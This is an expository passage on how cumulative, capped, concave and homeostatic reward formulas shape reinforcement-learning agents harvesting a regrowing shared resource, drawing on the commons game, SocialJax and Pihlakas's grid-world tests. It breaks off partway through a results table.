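# Satiable and cumulative rewards in simulations of shared resources

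## Shared resources, learning agents and the commons game

Researchers study shared resources by placing several software agents in a small simulated world where they harvest something that regrows, such as fish, grass or apples. An agent usually earns the same reward for every unit it takes, however many it has already taken. A designer can instead write a reward that stops once the agent has met some need and resumes when the need returns. Agents with this second kind of reward might take less, leave their rivals alone and preserve the supply, or they might strip the resource as fast as agents rewarded for every unit. The outcome depends on how the resource regrows and how the agents learn, so this section covers those first.

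### Stock, regrowth and restraint

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use and that is hard to keep others from using, where each unit one person takes is no longer available to anyone else. Fishing grounds, groundwater basins and pastures are the usual examples. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, distinguished the resource system from the units that people take from it. Many boats can share a fishing ground, but a fish caught by one is lost to the others. A weather forecast is also hard to withhold, but people can't overuse it because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

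The stock is the amount of the resource present at a given moment, and regrowth is the number of new units the stock produces per time step. Ostrom's condition for lasting use is that average withdrawal must not exceed average replenishment. But replenishment depends on the stock. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, trace the standard model of this dependence to the fishery economists Gordon and Schaefer, who wrote in the 1950s. In their model, more fishing brings in more fish up to the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per step that regrowth can replace indefinitely. Fishing beyond that point is over-appropriation. The boats take fish faster than regrowth replaces them, so the stock shrinks and later catches do too. Gordon himself doubted that large broods of fish need large numbers of spawning adults, but in a simulation the designer writes the dependence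 on stock into the rules.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, explained over-appropriation by imagining a herdsman who asks what he gains by adding one more animal to a common pasture. He keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but shares the loss from overgrazing with every other herdsman. A user who instead leaves a unit in place gives up the whole unit and gets back only a share of the regrowth it makes possible, or nothing if a neighbour takes the unit the next day. Dietz and colleagues note that if the neighbours do not hold back, the resource still collapses and the restrained user has also lost the short-term benefit.

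In game theory, this is a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone although everybody would gain if all changed together. Real communities often escape it. Dietz and colleagues review three decades of research in which some groups of users ruined their commons and others sustained theirs. They point out that Hardin's argument assumes narrow self-interest, open access, and no effective communication, trust or binding agreement. These assumptions are debatable for a fishing village but fit most simulated harvesters rather well, since these agents respond only to their own reward and cannot bargain.

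### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of improving an agent's behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, a mapping from situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. Its return is the total reward from a given step onward, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high expected return. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

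return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple within reach. With γ at 0.9, it counts for almost nothing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes the extreme case of γ at zero, where an agent that must walk to a rewarding object never gets there because the steps on the way give no reward. When a resource regrows, the discount factor determines how much the agent values future regrowth relative to an apple it could eat now.

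The standard model of several agents acting in the same world is a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, such as the positions of all agents and apples. All agents choose their actions at the same time. The state and this joint action determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives its own reward. The game is partially observable if each agent sees only part of the state.

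The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to let each one learn separately from its own observations and rewards. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) did this with two players in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They noted that each learner treats the other as part of the environment, so the environment seems to change as the other's policy changes, even though the rules stay fixed. Neither agent reasons about how the other will respond to its learning.

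Leibo and colleagues also proposed the kind of game that now serves as the usual test. In the prisoner's dilemma each player makes one choice, to cooperate or to defect. Overfishing does not come down to one choice like that: a fisher overfishes or holds back through a long course of conduct, some of it ambiguous. They therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which policies that pay the individual harm the group. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the test for any number of players. First, all players must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. Second, cooperating in a cooperative group must pay better than cooperating among defectors. Third, there must be a temptation to defect, from one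 or both of two sources:

- fear: when few others cooperate, a defector earns more than a cooperator
- greed: when many others cooperate, a defector earns more than a cooperator

Hughes and colleagues call the dilemma intertemporal if defection is the best policy over a short enough horizon and the damage comes later. Harvesting games fit this definition. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such games, still uses the same three conditions.

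### The rules of the commons game

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues introduced the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). They modelled it on laboratory experiments in which people moved a figure around a screen and earned money in proportion to what they collected.

- The world is a grid with walls, agents and apples. An agent harvests apples, and each agent's reward comes from its own harvest.
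- An agent sees a window that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side. It does not see the whole map.
- At each step it chooses one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, rotate left or right, fire a beam, or stand still.
- The beam reaches 20 squares ahead and is 5 squares wide. It removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps, which is called tagging.
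- An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map returns to its initial state.

Tagging carries no direct reward or penalty for either agent. The target loses 25 steps of harvesting, and the tagger loses the time it spends chasing and aiming. In the laboratory experiments, participants could instead pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred the tagging beam because it changes what happens in the game and not only the scores. Hughes and colleagues returned to fines in their version, Harvest, so results on punishment do not transfer directly between the two games.

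The remaining rule, regrowth, is what turns the game into a commons. In Leibo and colleagues' earlier apple game, Gathering, an apple came back after a fixed delay whatever the players did, so they could fight over the supply but could not destroy it. In the commons game, the chance that an apple reappears at an empty site depends on how many apples remain within a distance of 2 squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
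|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| more than 4 | 0.1 |

The agents do not receive this table. Each agent trains a neural network to estimate the return from each of the eight actions, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent acts entirely at random at the start of training, and by the end one action in ten is still random. The discount factor is 0.99.

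### One patch, step by step

In a patch of five apple sites arranged in a plus sign, with no other apples nearby, every site is within 2 squares of every other. The number of apples in the patch is therefore also the number near each empty site. The calculations below apply the published rule and are not training results.

| Apples left | Empty sites | Chance per empty site | Expected new apples per step |
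|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When an agent takes the first apple from a full patch of five, a replacement grows in about 20 steps on average. After it takes a second, the patch produces a new apple about every 10 steps, its fastest rate, because two sites are empty and each still has three neighbouring apples. Taking a third lowers the chance of regrowth at each empty site from 0.05 to 0.01 per step, and the average wait for a new apple rises to more than 30 steps. Taking a fourth leaves one apple, and the patch needs about 90 steps to refill if the agent then stops harvesting. If the agent takes the fifth, no site has a neighbouring apple, so nothing can regrow for the rest of the episode.

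An agent with the patch to itself has good reason to stop at three, because it can then collect roughly a hundred new apples over an episode, whereas stripping the patch yields five. Discounting narrows the gap. With one point per apple and γ at 0.99, stopping at three is worth about 12 points and stripping the patch about 5. With γ at 0.9, the values are about 3 and 4, so a sufficiently short-sighted agent would destroy even a private patch.

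Suppose several equally quick agents with γ at 0.99 share the patch. If they all stop when three apples remain, they divide the 12 points. If one agent takes the last three apples, it gets those plus its share of the first two. With two agents, restraint still earns more, 6 points against 4. With four, taking the last three earns more, 3.5 points against 3, and with twelve, the number that Perolat and colleagues used in several experiments, it earns a little over 3 points against 1. This is greed in the sense of the three conditions above. Fear is present at any group size, because an agent that holds back while others take the last three apples loses its share of them and saves none. On a full map agents can move to other patches, so these figures are only a guide to the incentives.

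Later versions of the game use the same regrowth mechanism with different numbers. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, the chances of regrowth are 0.001 with one apple nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.025 with three or more. The same plus-shaped patch would yield at most one apple every 20 steps, and a lone surviving apple would take about 250 steps to produce its first neighbour instead of 25. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a variant called HarvestPatch, in which all apples grow in separate patches of this kind and an apple cannot regrow while a player stands on its square. How much an agent can harvest without ruining a patch therefore depends on the version.

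### Four measures of a group's behaviour

The return is a fair summary of a single learner's success, but it can mislead for a group, since one agent may prosper while the commons collapses for the rest. Perolat and colleagues therefore track four quantities.

Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per time step. With a fixed payment per apple, it amounts to the group's harvest.

Equality measures how evenly the agents share that total. It equals 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the usual statistic for income inequality. It is 1 when all agents earn the same and about 0.08 when one agent out of twelve earns everything.

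Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, a group that harvests steadily scores near 500, while one that uses up the resource in the first 200 steps scores below 200.

Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning not serving a time-out. With twelve agents and no tagging it is 12.

Perolat and colleagues compute the first three measures from rewards and the fourth from time-outs, so none of them tracks the stock of apples. A group that left every apple alone until late in the episode and then ate them all would score very well on sustainability. In their version of the game, Guo and colleagues measure the stock directly by counting the apples left on the map.

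## How cumulative and satiable rewards are written

A designer can make the reward for eating apples run out in several ways, and the choice affects more than when the reward stops. Some formulas count only what the agent has eaten. Others give the agent a simulated body with an energy level that rises when it eats and falls over time.

### Formulas that count the harvest

A cumulative reward pays a fixed amount p for each of the k units that the agent eats in a step:

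r = p × k

An agent can learn from a cumulative reward without any information about itself, because each apple earns the same reward no matter what the agent has eaten before. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) uses this kind of reward in "Food Unbounded", the simplest of a set of grid-world tests for AI safety, to check that an agent can pursue a goal at all.

A capped reward pays the same amount per unit, but only for the first C units in each period of, say, 100 steps. If c is the number of units the agent has already been paid for in the current period, then

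r = p × min(k, C − c)

This formula and the survival reward further on are illustrations, not published designs. The agent has to observe c and, preferably, the time left until the count returns to zero. Otherwise the same apple in the same view sometimes gives a reward of p and sometimes gives nothing, and a learner without memory can only estimate the average. Beyond the cap, another apple brings neither reward nor penalty, so the agent's only reason to leave it is that the apple, or the regrowth, may be useful in a later period.

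A concave reward keeps paying, but pays less for each further unit. Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, used a concave payoff in a model of natural selection between impulsive and planning foragers. A forager that consumes an amount z gains

z / (a + z)

where a smaller a makes the gain flatten sooner. The gain approaches 1 but never reaches it. In the model, impulsive foragers eat each find at once, and planners spread it evenly over the time until the next one. With a at 0.8, one of the values in the paper, eating a whole unit at once brings 0.56. Ten portions of a tenth bring 0.11 each, or 1.11 in all, so the planner gets twice as much from the same food.

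This advantage of pacing does not carry over directly to a commons. Toupo and colleagues' planners pace themselves with food they already own, whereas an apple left on a shared patch may go to a rival. If a simulation lets agents store food, a concave reward gives them a reason to eat slowly but none to harvest slowly. For the reward per apple to shrink over a meal, z also has to be a running total, which the agent has to observe. If z is instead the amount eaten in a single step, an agent that eats one apple per step earns 1/(a + 1) every time, which is a cumulative reward with a different value per apple.

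### Drive and set point

The remaining formulas require an agent with a body. Most of them draw on the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 proposal that animals act to reduce a drive, a kind of discomfort that grows as the body moves away from its ideal condition. According to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), Hull's theory could not explain why animals eat or drink before they have any deficit.

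A learning agent can avoid this problem because it works towards future rewards. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) therefore makes drive reduction the reward of such an agent. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) develops the theory in more detail, with proofs and simulations of animal experiments.

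They describe the body by a list of internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as energy, water and temperature. Each variable has a set point, marked with an asterisk, at which it causes no drive. The drive measures the distance of the whole body from its set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control the shape. Keramati and Gutkin recommend n > m > 1. A hungrier agent then gets more reward from the same meal, a bigger meal pays more as long as it does not overshoot, and the agent avoids gambles with its food supply. A strong need of another sort, such as thirst, lowers the reward for eating. (The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n, which looks like a slip, since food would then be worth less to a hungrier agent.)

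The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive has fallen:

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Here β is a positive constant that sets the scale. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses this reward in simulations with two agents. Each agent has a single need, energy, and its drive is the square of the distance between its energy level and the set point.

Because the drive counts distance in either direction, this reward is two-sided. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, note that eating at or above the set point raises the drive and so brings a negative reward. A designer who wants food to become worthless but not harmful can count deficits only:

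D = max(0, h* − h)²

Pihlakas's "Food Homeostasis" environment penalises excess differently. The agent loses points whenever its food level is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. The penalty depends on the current level rather than its latest change, and the ideal is a range between the thresholds rather than a single value.

All of these designs make the reward for an apple depend on the agent's internal condition, so the agent must be able to sense that condition. Keramati and Gutkin pointed out in 2011 that the learner has to treat internal and external circumstances together as its state. The number of combinations then grows quickly, which makes learning harder. Laurencon and colleagues let the agent sense the difference between each internal variable and its set point. Pihlakas, like Yoshida and Man, adds the body's signals to the agent's observations of the world.

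Finally, a survival reward is 1 for every step the agent is alive and 0 after its death. Eating brings no immediate reward and matters only because it postpones death. The agent again has to observe its energy to tell a necessary meal from a useless one. Yoshida and Man combine drive with a survival limit. In their simulation on a small grid, energy has a set point of 0, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

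### What a homeostatic agent maximises

An agent that earns reward whenever it reduces its hunger might seem to have an interest in eating as often as possible. Keramati and Gutkin showed that it does not. With β at 1, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once as a loss and one step later, discounted, as a gain. D₁, for example, enters as −D₁ + γD₁, which is −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

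return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The formula has no term for the number of meals, and the agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with. It can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives, which means getting close to the set point soon and staying there.

The published proof covers paths that end at the set point. The same formula holds for an agent that keeps living and getting hungry, as long as its drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. Laurencon and colleagues extended the equivalence to continuous time for bodies with bounded internal variables.

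Discounting is essential here because, with γ at 1, the intermediate drives cancel out and the sum equals the first drive minus the last. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walker who starts on a hill and must reach a pick-up point an hour later. If each metre of height counts the same whenever it is climbed or descended, climbs and descents cancel and the route doesn't matter. If early height counts for more, the best plan is to go down quickly and stay at the bottom for as long as possible.

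The formula also gives an agent no reason to starve itself for a larger reward at its next meal, because it loses reward as its hunger builds up and the meal only restores what it lost. Keramati and Gutkin mention earlier hunger-dependent rewards that lack this property because they multiply the size of a meal by the current deficit. An agent might burn 0.003 units of energy per step and gain 0.1 from an apple. If it eats whenever its deficit reaches 0.1, the product is 0.01 per apple. If it lets the deficit grow to 0.5 and then eats at the same rate as before, the product is 0.05. The multiplied reward thus encourages the agent to stay hungry, although in the long run it eats no less.

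Similar formulas can also favor different behavior when the agent can die. Instead of rewarding the agent for reducing its drive, one could penalize it by its drive at every step, r = −D. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order if the agent lives forever. But if the episode ends when the agent dies, the penalties end too, and a starving agent may do better by dying early. With the drive-reduction reward it gains nothing from dying, because the sum of its rewards still includes a loss equal to that of remaining at its last drive forever.

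### Ten apples under six formulas

Suppose an agent has the body from Yoshida and Man's grid simulation. Its energy falls by 0.003 per step, an apple adds 0.1, the set point is 0 and β is 100. It starts hungry, with its energy at −0.5, and eats one apple in each of ten steps, for a net gain of 0.097 per step. The fixed payment is one point per apple. The cap is three apples per 100 steps, about what this body burns in that time. The concave reward uses a = 1, and z is the total eaten so far. These figures are calculated from the formulas, without discounting.

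| Apple | Energy afterwards | Fixed | Capped | Concave | Homeostatic, deficit only | Homeostatic, two-sided | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.403 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.306 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.209 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.112 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.015 | 1 | 0 | 0.033 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1 |
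| 6 | 0.082 | 1 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.02 | −0.65 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.179 | 1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | −2.53 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.276 | 1 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | −4.41 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.373 | 1 | 0 | 0.011 | 0 | −6.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 1 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 | −8.18 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 3 | 0.909 | 25.00 | 2.91 | 10 |

The designer chooses the scale of each formula, so values can be compared within a column but not across columns. The fixed reward is the same for every apple. The capped reward drops to zero after three apples, while the agent is still hungry, because the cap doesn't depend on hunger. Both homeostatic rewards fall steeply until the fifth apple brings the agent almost to its set point. After that, the deficit-only reward vanishes and the two-sided reward turns negative.

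The survival column is also flat, but here the reason is that the agent would have received the same ten points without eating. The apples add reward later by extending the agent's life. If it never found food again, it would live for about 167 steps without this meal, 333 with five apples and 500 with all ten. With γ at 0.99, the first five apples add about 15 points to its return and the next five only about 3. A survival reward therefore acts like a concave one on an agent that discounts future rewards, even though its formula does not look concave.

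The negative entries in the two-sided column overstate how much the agent loses by overeating. It takes about 157 steps to burn off the surplus, and the agent earns reward for doing nothing as its energy falls back towards the set point. Without discounting, this reward would make up for all of the roughly 22 points it lost on the last five apples. With γ at 0.99, the reward is still worth about 14 points, so only part of the penalty remains.

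The deficit-only reward does not penalize the surplus, and the surplus is useful because it delays hunger for those same 157 steps. If food may be scarce later, an agent with this reward should overeat whenever it can, unless the simulation limits how much energy its body can hold.

### Diminishing returns, satiation and over-satiation

Discussions of limited needs often confuse diminishing returns, satiation and over-satiation. With diminishing returns, each unit is worth less than the one before but always worth something. With satiation, the next unit is worth nothing, and with over-satiation it does harm. In the table, the concave column shows diminishing returns, the capped and deficit-only columns end in satiation, and the two-sided column ends in over-satiation.

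The difference appears when food is easy to get. An agent with a concave reward stops eating only if there is some penalty for getting food. If reaching each apple subtracted 0.02 points, the agent would take six apples in the example and leave the seventh, which would add only 0.018. With no penalty, it would never stop. A satiated agent stops if there is any penalty at all, but without one it has no reason to refuse food, unless the food might be worth something to it later. Only over-satiation gives an agent an immediate reason to refuse an apple it could take without penalty.

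The squared drive combines diminishing returns below the set point, a reward near zero around it and losses beyond it, so the total reward from a meal first rises with its size and then falls. Pihlakas thinks homeostasis suits biological final goals such as food and water, which have a natural limit, while diminishing returns suit instrumental and business goals such as collecting money, which have no such limit.

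Adding a cumulative reward to a satiable one can undo the limit on consumption. Keramati and Gutkin studied a homeostatic agent that receives a flat bonus T for each portion, as a model of food that is tastier than it is nourishing. In their simulation, the agent ate more in total and its internal state settled above the set point. For a squared drive, they show that the bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the nourishment in one portion. In the example above, a bonus of one point per apple would raise the set point by 0.05, or half an apple, and a bonus of ten points would raise it by 0.5.

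That flat bonus is a cumulative reward added to a homeostatic one. Pihlakas's "Food Homeostasis" combines the two by scoring the food eaten as well as deficiency and excess. The bonus's effect depends on the shape of the drive. A squared drive eventually outweighs any fixed bonus. If the drive grows only in proportion to the distance from the set point, a large enough bonus makes every further apple worth eating. If the drive counts only deficits, a bonus of any size has that effect.

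### A need that returns

An agent with a satiable reward will eat a certain amount and then stop for good only if its internal state stays the same when it does nothing. Laurencon and colleagues point out that Keramati and Gutkin's original theory assumes this, so the agent has to reach its set point only once. They considered this unrealistic and gave their agents bodies whose condition keeps changing even when the agents do nothing.

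In the example, an agent whose energy never fell would eat five apples and then stop. With a loss of 0.003 per step, it needs another apple about every 33 steps to stay near its set point, or about 30 apples in 1,000 steps and 300 in 10,000. A satiable reward therefore limits the rate at which an agent has reason to eat, but not the total. The cap has the same effect because the count resets every period.

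The designer's choice of body determines how often an agent needs to eat. Yoshida and Man used a loss of 0.003 per step on their grid but 0.001 in a second simulation, where agents move in open two-dimensional space. The same apple lasts three times as long in the second, and the agent needs only 10 in 1,000 steps. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that future work might model addiction and obesity by letting the set point shift with experience. Such an agent would eat more each time its set point rose. Whether a commons can supply a steady demand depends on its regrowth.

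Even a limited need can lead to constant eating if the agent has no safe way to wait. Yoshida and Man give an example in a game they built to study food sharing. An agent has two energy levels, high and low. At each step, a high level drops to low with a probability of 0.1, and eating sets it back to high. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. The agent can either eat or pass the food to a partner. Although one meal fills the need completely, eating at every step is best for the agent's own drive, because any step without food carries a risk of dropping to low.

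In that game, excess is impossible and the food does not run out. A body that stores energy and is harmed by surplus, like the one in the table, gives the agent much more reason to pause between meals. Agents with satiable rewards can therefore seek quite different amounts of food, and predicting how much they will seek requires knowing the body as well as the formula, so a simulation needs to specify both.

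### The claim that limited needs make agents less greedy

Pihlakas hypothesises that agents with homeostatic goals should be less greedy than agents that maximise without limit, and that homeostasis removes the motives that would turn an agent into a "utility monster". The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a being that gets so much benefit from every resource that it would seem right to give it everything.

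His main reason is that excess is harmful. If too much food is bad for the goal that food serves, an agent that understands its goal will stop taking food and leave the rest for others. He calls this restraint "proto-cooperative" because it benefits others even if the agent doesn't care about them.

Pihlakas also argues that an agent with a bounded goal has less to gain from extreme actions, because one more success can add at most a little to its reward. He thinks this may also weaken Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

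Another reason to make rewards satiable is that an agent may have several needs. Food can't make up for a lack of water, so an agent that has eaten enough should drink instead of piling up food. Pihlakas expects diminishing returns to have a similar effect on open-ended goals, because an agent that has plenty of gold gains more by looking for silver.

The argument is plausible for the next apple, because a sated agent with a two-sided reward loses reward by eating it, as the table shows. The argument is weaker for later apples. A homeostatic agent minimises its drive over the whole discounted future, so tomorrow's supply affects how well it does even if it is sated today. Depending on the rules, it could protect that supply by leaving apples to regrow or by keeping rivals away from them. The reward formula alone doesn't determine which of these an agent will learn.

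Pihlakas's own environments do not directly test the hypothesis in a commons. In "Food Sustainability", food regrows more slowly as it becomes scarce and stops regrowing once it is gone, but the score counts only food eaten. "Food Sharing" has two agents and penalizes hunger but not overeating. Its single food source never runs out, and an agent earns points directly whenever it lets the other one eat.

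## What agents do when every unit pays

Since 2017, researchers have trained agents that get a fixed reward for each apple they collect. These agents are the baseline for judging whether limited needs make agents less greedy. An agent trained this way can learn to preserve a resource it has to itself, but groups usually learn to deplete a shared one, and they do more damage as they become more skilled.

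### A single harvester

Perolat and colleagues began with one agent on a small map. An agent moving at random there would sometimes eat every apple, but the trained agent avoided this. Its returns rose steadily, and by the end of training it had nearly learned the best policy for that map, which is to take apples slowly enough that they grow back.

An unlimited reward doesn't necessarily lead a lone agent to exhaust its resource. As the five-apple patch showed, a patient agent without rivals earns more by leaving some apples than by stripping the patch. A lone agent may still ruin its supply because it is short-sighted or has not learned enough, but it can then do better by changing its own policy.

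### Three phases of group training

For the group experiments, Perolat and colleagues used a larger open map that one agent could not clear alone but several harvesting at once could clear easily. Each agent learned independently, using the deep Q-network (DQN) method outlined earlier. The group passed through three phases, which the researchers called naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

The naïvety phase lasted about 900 episodes, and apples stayed plentiful throughout. The agents began by acting at random, so they drifted across the map and ate whatever apples they walked over. This was enough to bring the harvest close to the highest the group ever reached. Over time they learned to head for dense clusters of apples, where a step is more likely to bring a reward. They also learned not to fire the beam, because removing a rival gains an agent little when apples are plentiful, and every shot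 uses up a step.

The tragedy phase began once the agents had become good at harvesting. Each ate as fast as it could, which left the apples no time to recover. In a recorded episode from this phase, the apples were gone after about 500 steps, and none grew back for the rest of the episode. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the very start, when they moved at random.

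No single agent had a reason to slow down as the harvest fell, because it would get only a small share of any regrowth. The same is true in the five-apple patch with four agents, where an agent gets more reward by taking the last apples than by leaving them. The regrowth rule was the same during naïvety, but the agents were too aimless then to exhaust a patch often. As each agent became faster, the others gained less by waiting.

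Maturity began around episode 1,500, and fighting drove the recovery. When only a few apples are left, an agent that tags a rival can eat apples the rival would otherwise have taken, so tagging brings a reward that it doesn't bring when apples are plentiful. The agents first used the beam when apples were very scarce, then at increasing levels of abundance. The peace measure fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, both ending slightly above their levels from before the tragedy.

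The beam helped the apples regrow by taking harvesters off the map. A tagged agent is removed for 25 steps, so one hit about every four steps keeps six agents of a group of twelve out of play on average. During a single time-out, a patch with three of its five apples left regains 1.4 on average if nobody eats there. (Both figures are calculated from the published rules and are not training results.) The agents still in play also have more reason to wait, since restraint in such a patch earns more reward when two agents share it but not when four do.

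Perolat and colleagues checked this explanation by training agents without the beam on the same open map. Sustainability was considerably lower than in the group that could tag, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, so more practice alone had not taught them restraint. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), a study of reputation among harvesting agents, concludes that sustainability in this game comes from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint. That seems right about the cause, but exclusion can make restraint worthwhile. In a related experiment, the only agent with a beam held a territory and harvested sustainably inside it.

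It is hard to tell how reliably the three phases occur. One reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues asked how many runs the training curves averaged and requested the source code, but the published caption still doesn't give the number of runs. The paper also describes the set-up inconsistently. It gives the beam's length as 10 squares for this experiment but 20 in the general description, and the length of an episode as 1,000 steps in some places and 1,100 in another.

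### A test in which random play wins

Skilled harvesting can go wrong even when an agent is alone. Pihlakas's suite of grid-world tests includes a regrowing food supply for a single agent.

The suite has eight main environments in addition to the simple Food Unbounded test. In the 2025 version, the agent moves in a playable area of 5 by 5 squares. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms: DQN, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and A2C (advantage actor-critic). PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated returns. He combined each algorithm with three network designs and ran 100 trials per combination. In each trial, he trained from scratch for about one million steps, then ran 100 test episodes of 400 steps. Each test had two versions, one with a layout that changed between episodes and one with a fixed layout.

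Pihlakas also tested an agent that acts at random, an agent with hand-written rules, and the language model GPT-4o-mini. He intended the random agent's score to be roughly the lowest to expect in each environment and the rule-based agent's score to be roughly the highest. GPT-4o-mini had only one trial, with one practice episode and no change to its weights.

The order is reversed in Food Sustainability, where the food supply can die out but the score counts only food eaten. New food appears in random places, but only while the agent isn't eating. The table gives average scores and, where there were several network designs, the range across the three.

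| Agent | Food Unbounded, changing layout | Food Sustainability, changing layout | Food Unbounded, fixed layout | Food Sustainability, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | 9.04 | 0.85 | 9.04 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | 1.03 to 1.91 | 19.75 | 1.63 to 2.08 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | 1.11 to 4.67 | 15.80 to 17.77 | 1.23 to 5.88 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 1.66 | 8.10 to 16.00 | 0.16 to 1.29 |
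| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | 1.05 | – | – |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 0.64 | 19.90 | 0.64 |

Pihlakas attributes the random agent's lead to its slow start. The agent takes a while to bump into its first food, and by then food has grown all over the map. Food also stops growing while an agent eats, which probably widens the lead, because the random agent keeps wandering off its food and letting growth resume.

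The hand-written agent has no such delay. It uses the same code in every environment, with rules for seeking food and keeping a healthy food level but too little about preserving the supply, so it starts eating before the food has had time to spread. The rules about a healthy food level evidently did not prevent this. That is only weak evidence about satiable rewards, because this agent does not learn and Pihlakas reports its score but not how much food it left.

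In Food Unbounded, DQN and GPT-4o-mini collect food about as well as the hand-written rules. All three do badly once the supply depends on restraint, and their skill at collecting food is the likely cause. A2C with a changing layout scored below the random agent even in Food Unbounded, so it may have scored low in Food Sustainability because it found little to eat. With a fixed layout, A2C learned to collect food, but its Food Sustainability scores were just as low.

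With a fixed layout, one PPO design scored 5.88 in Food Sustainability, well below the random agent but far above the other two PPO designs, which scored 1.23 and 1.55. All three were about equally good in Food Unbounded, so being good at finding food evidently doesn't mean an agent will exhaust it.

In both simulations, agents did worse once they had learned to harvest efficiently, but the incentives differed. An agent in the commons game that held back alone would have lost apples to its rivals. Pihlakas's agent had no rivals and would have earned more reward by waiting. Longer training might correct that mistake, but in the commons game training caused the tragedy.

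Restraint is probably also harder to discover in Food Sustainability than it was for the single agent in the commons game. An apple left unpicked in the commons game helps nearby apples regrow, so the benefit appears close to where the agent held back. In Food Sustainability, new food appears in random places some time after the agent has stopped eating, which makes it difficult for a learner to connect the food with the pause.

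### Newer algorithms

The 2017 recovery occurred in agents trained with DQN. Multi-agent researchers have since largely switched to methods that adjust the policy directly, especially PPO. When agents trained with these methods are each rewarded for their own harvest, the tragedy of the commons usually persists.

The most direct test comes from *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), which trained PPO agents in the commons game with one point per apple. The agents consistently ended up over-harvesting and did not recover even after prolonged training. Off-policy methods, which can learn from experience gathered under an earlier policy, behaved differently in the long run.

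DQN is an off-policy method that learns from stored experience, and the 2017 agents also took a random action one time in ten. They therefore still fired the beam occasionally and could learn what tagging was worth once apples became scarce. PPO learns only from what the current policy does, so agents that have almost stopped firing get little evidence about the beam. This could explain the difference, but it is a conjecture.

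The most detailed figures come from SocialJax, by Guo and colleagues, in which seven agents harvest apples on three maps derived from Melting Pot. One map is open, one has two rooms with one entrance each, and one has two rooms with two entrances each. Guo and colleagues trained the agents with independent PPO, giving them either individual rewards for only the apples they ate themselves or a shared reward based on the whole group's harvest.

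| Map | Return, own apples only | Return, shared reward | Apples left, own apples only | Apples left, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.91 | 23.68 |
| One entrance per room | 71 | 338 | 1.71 | 17.57 |
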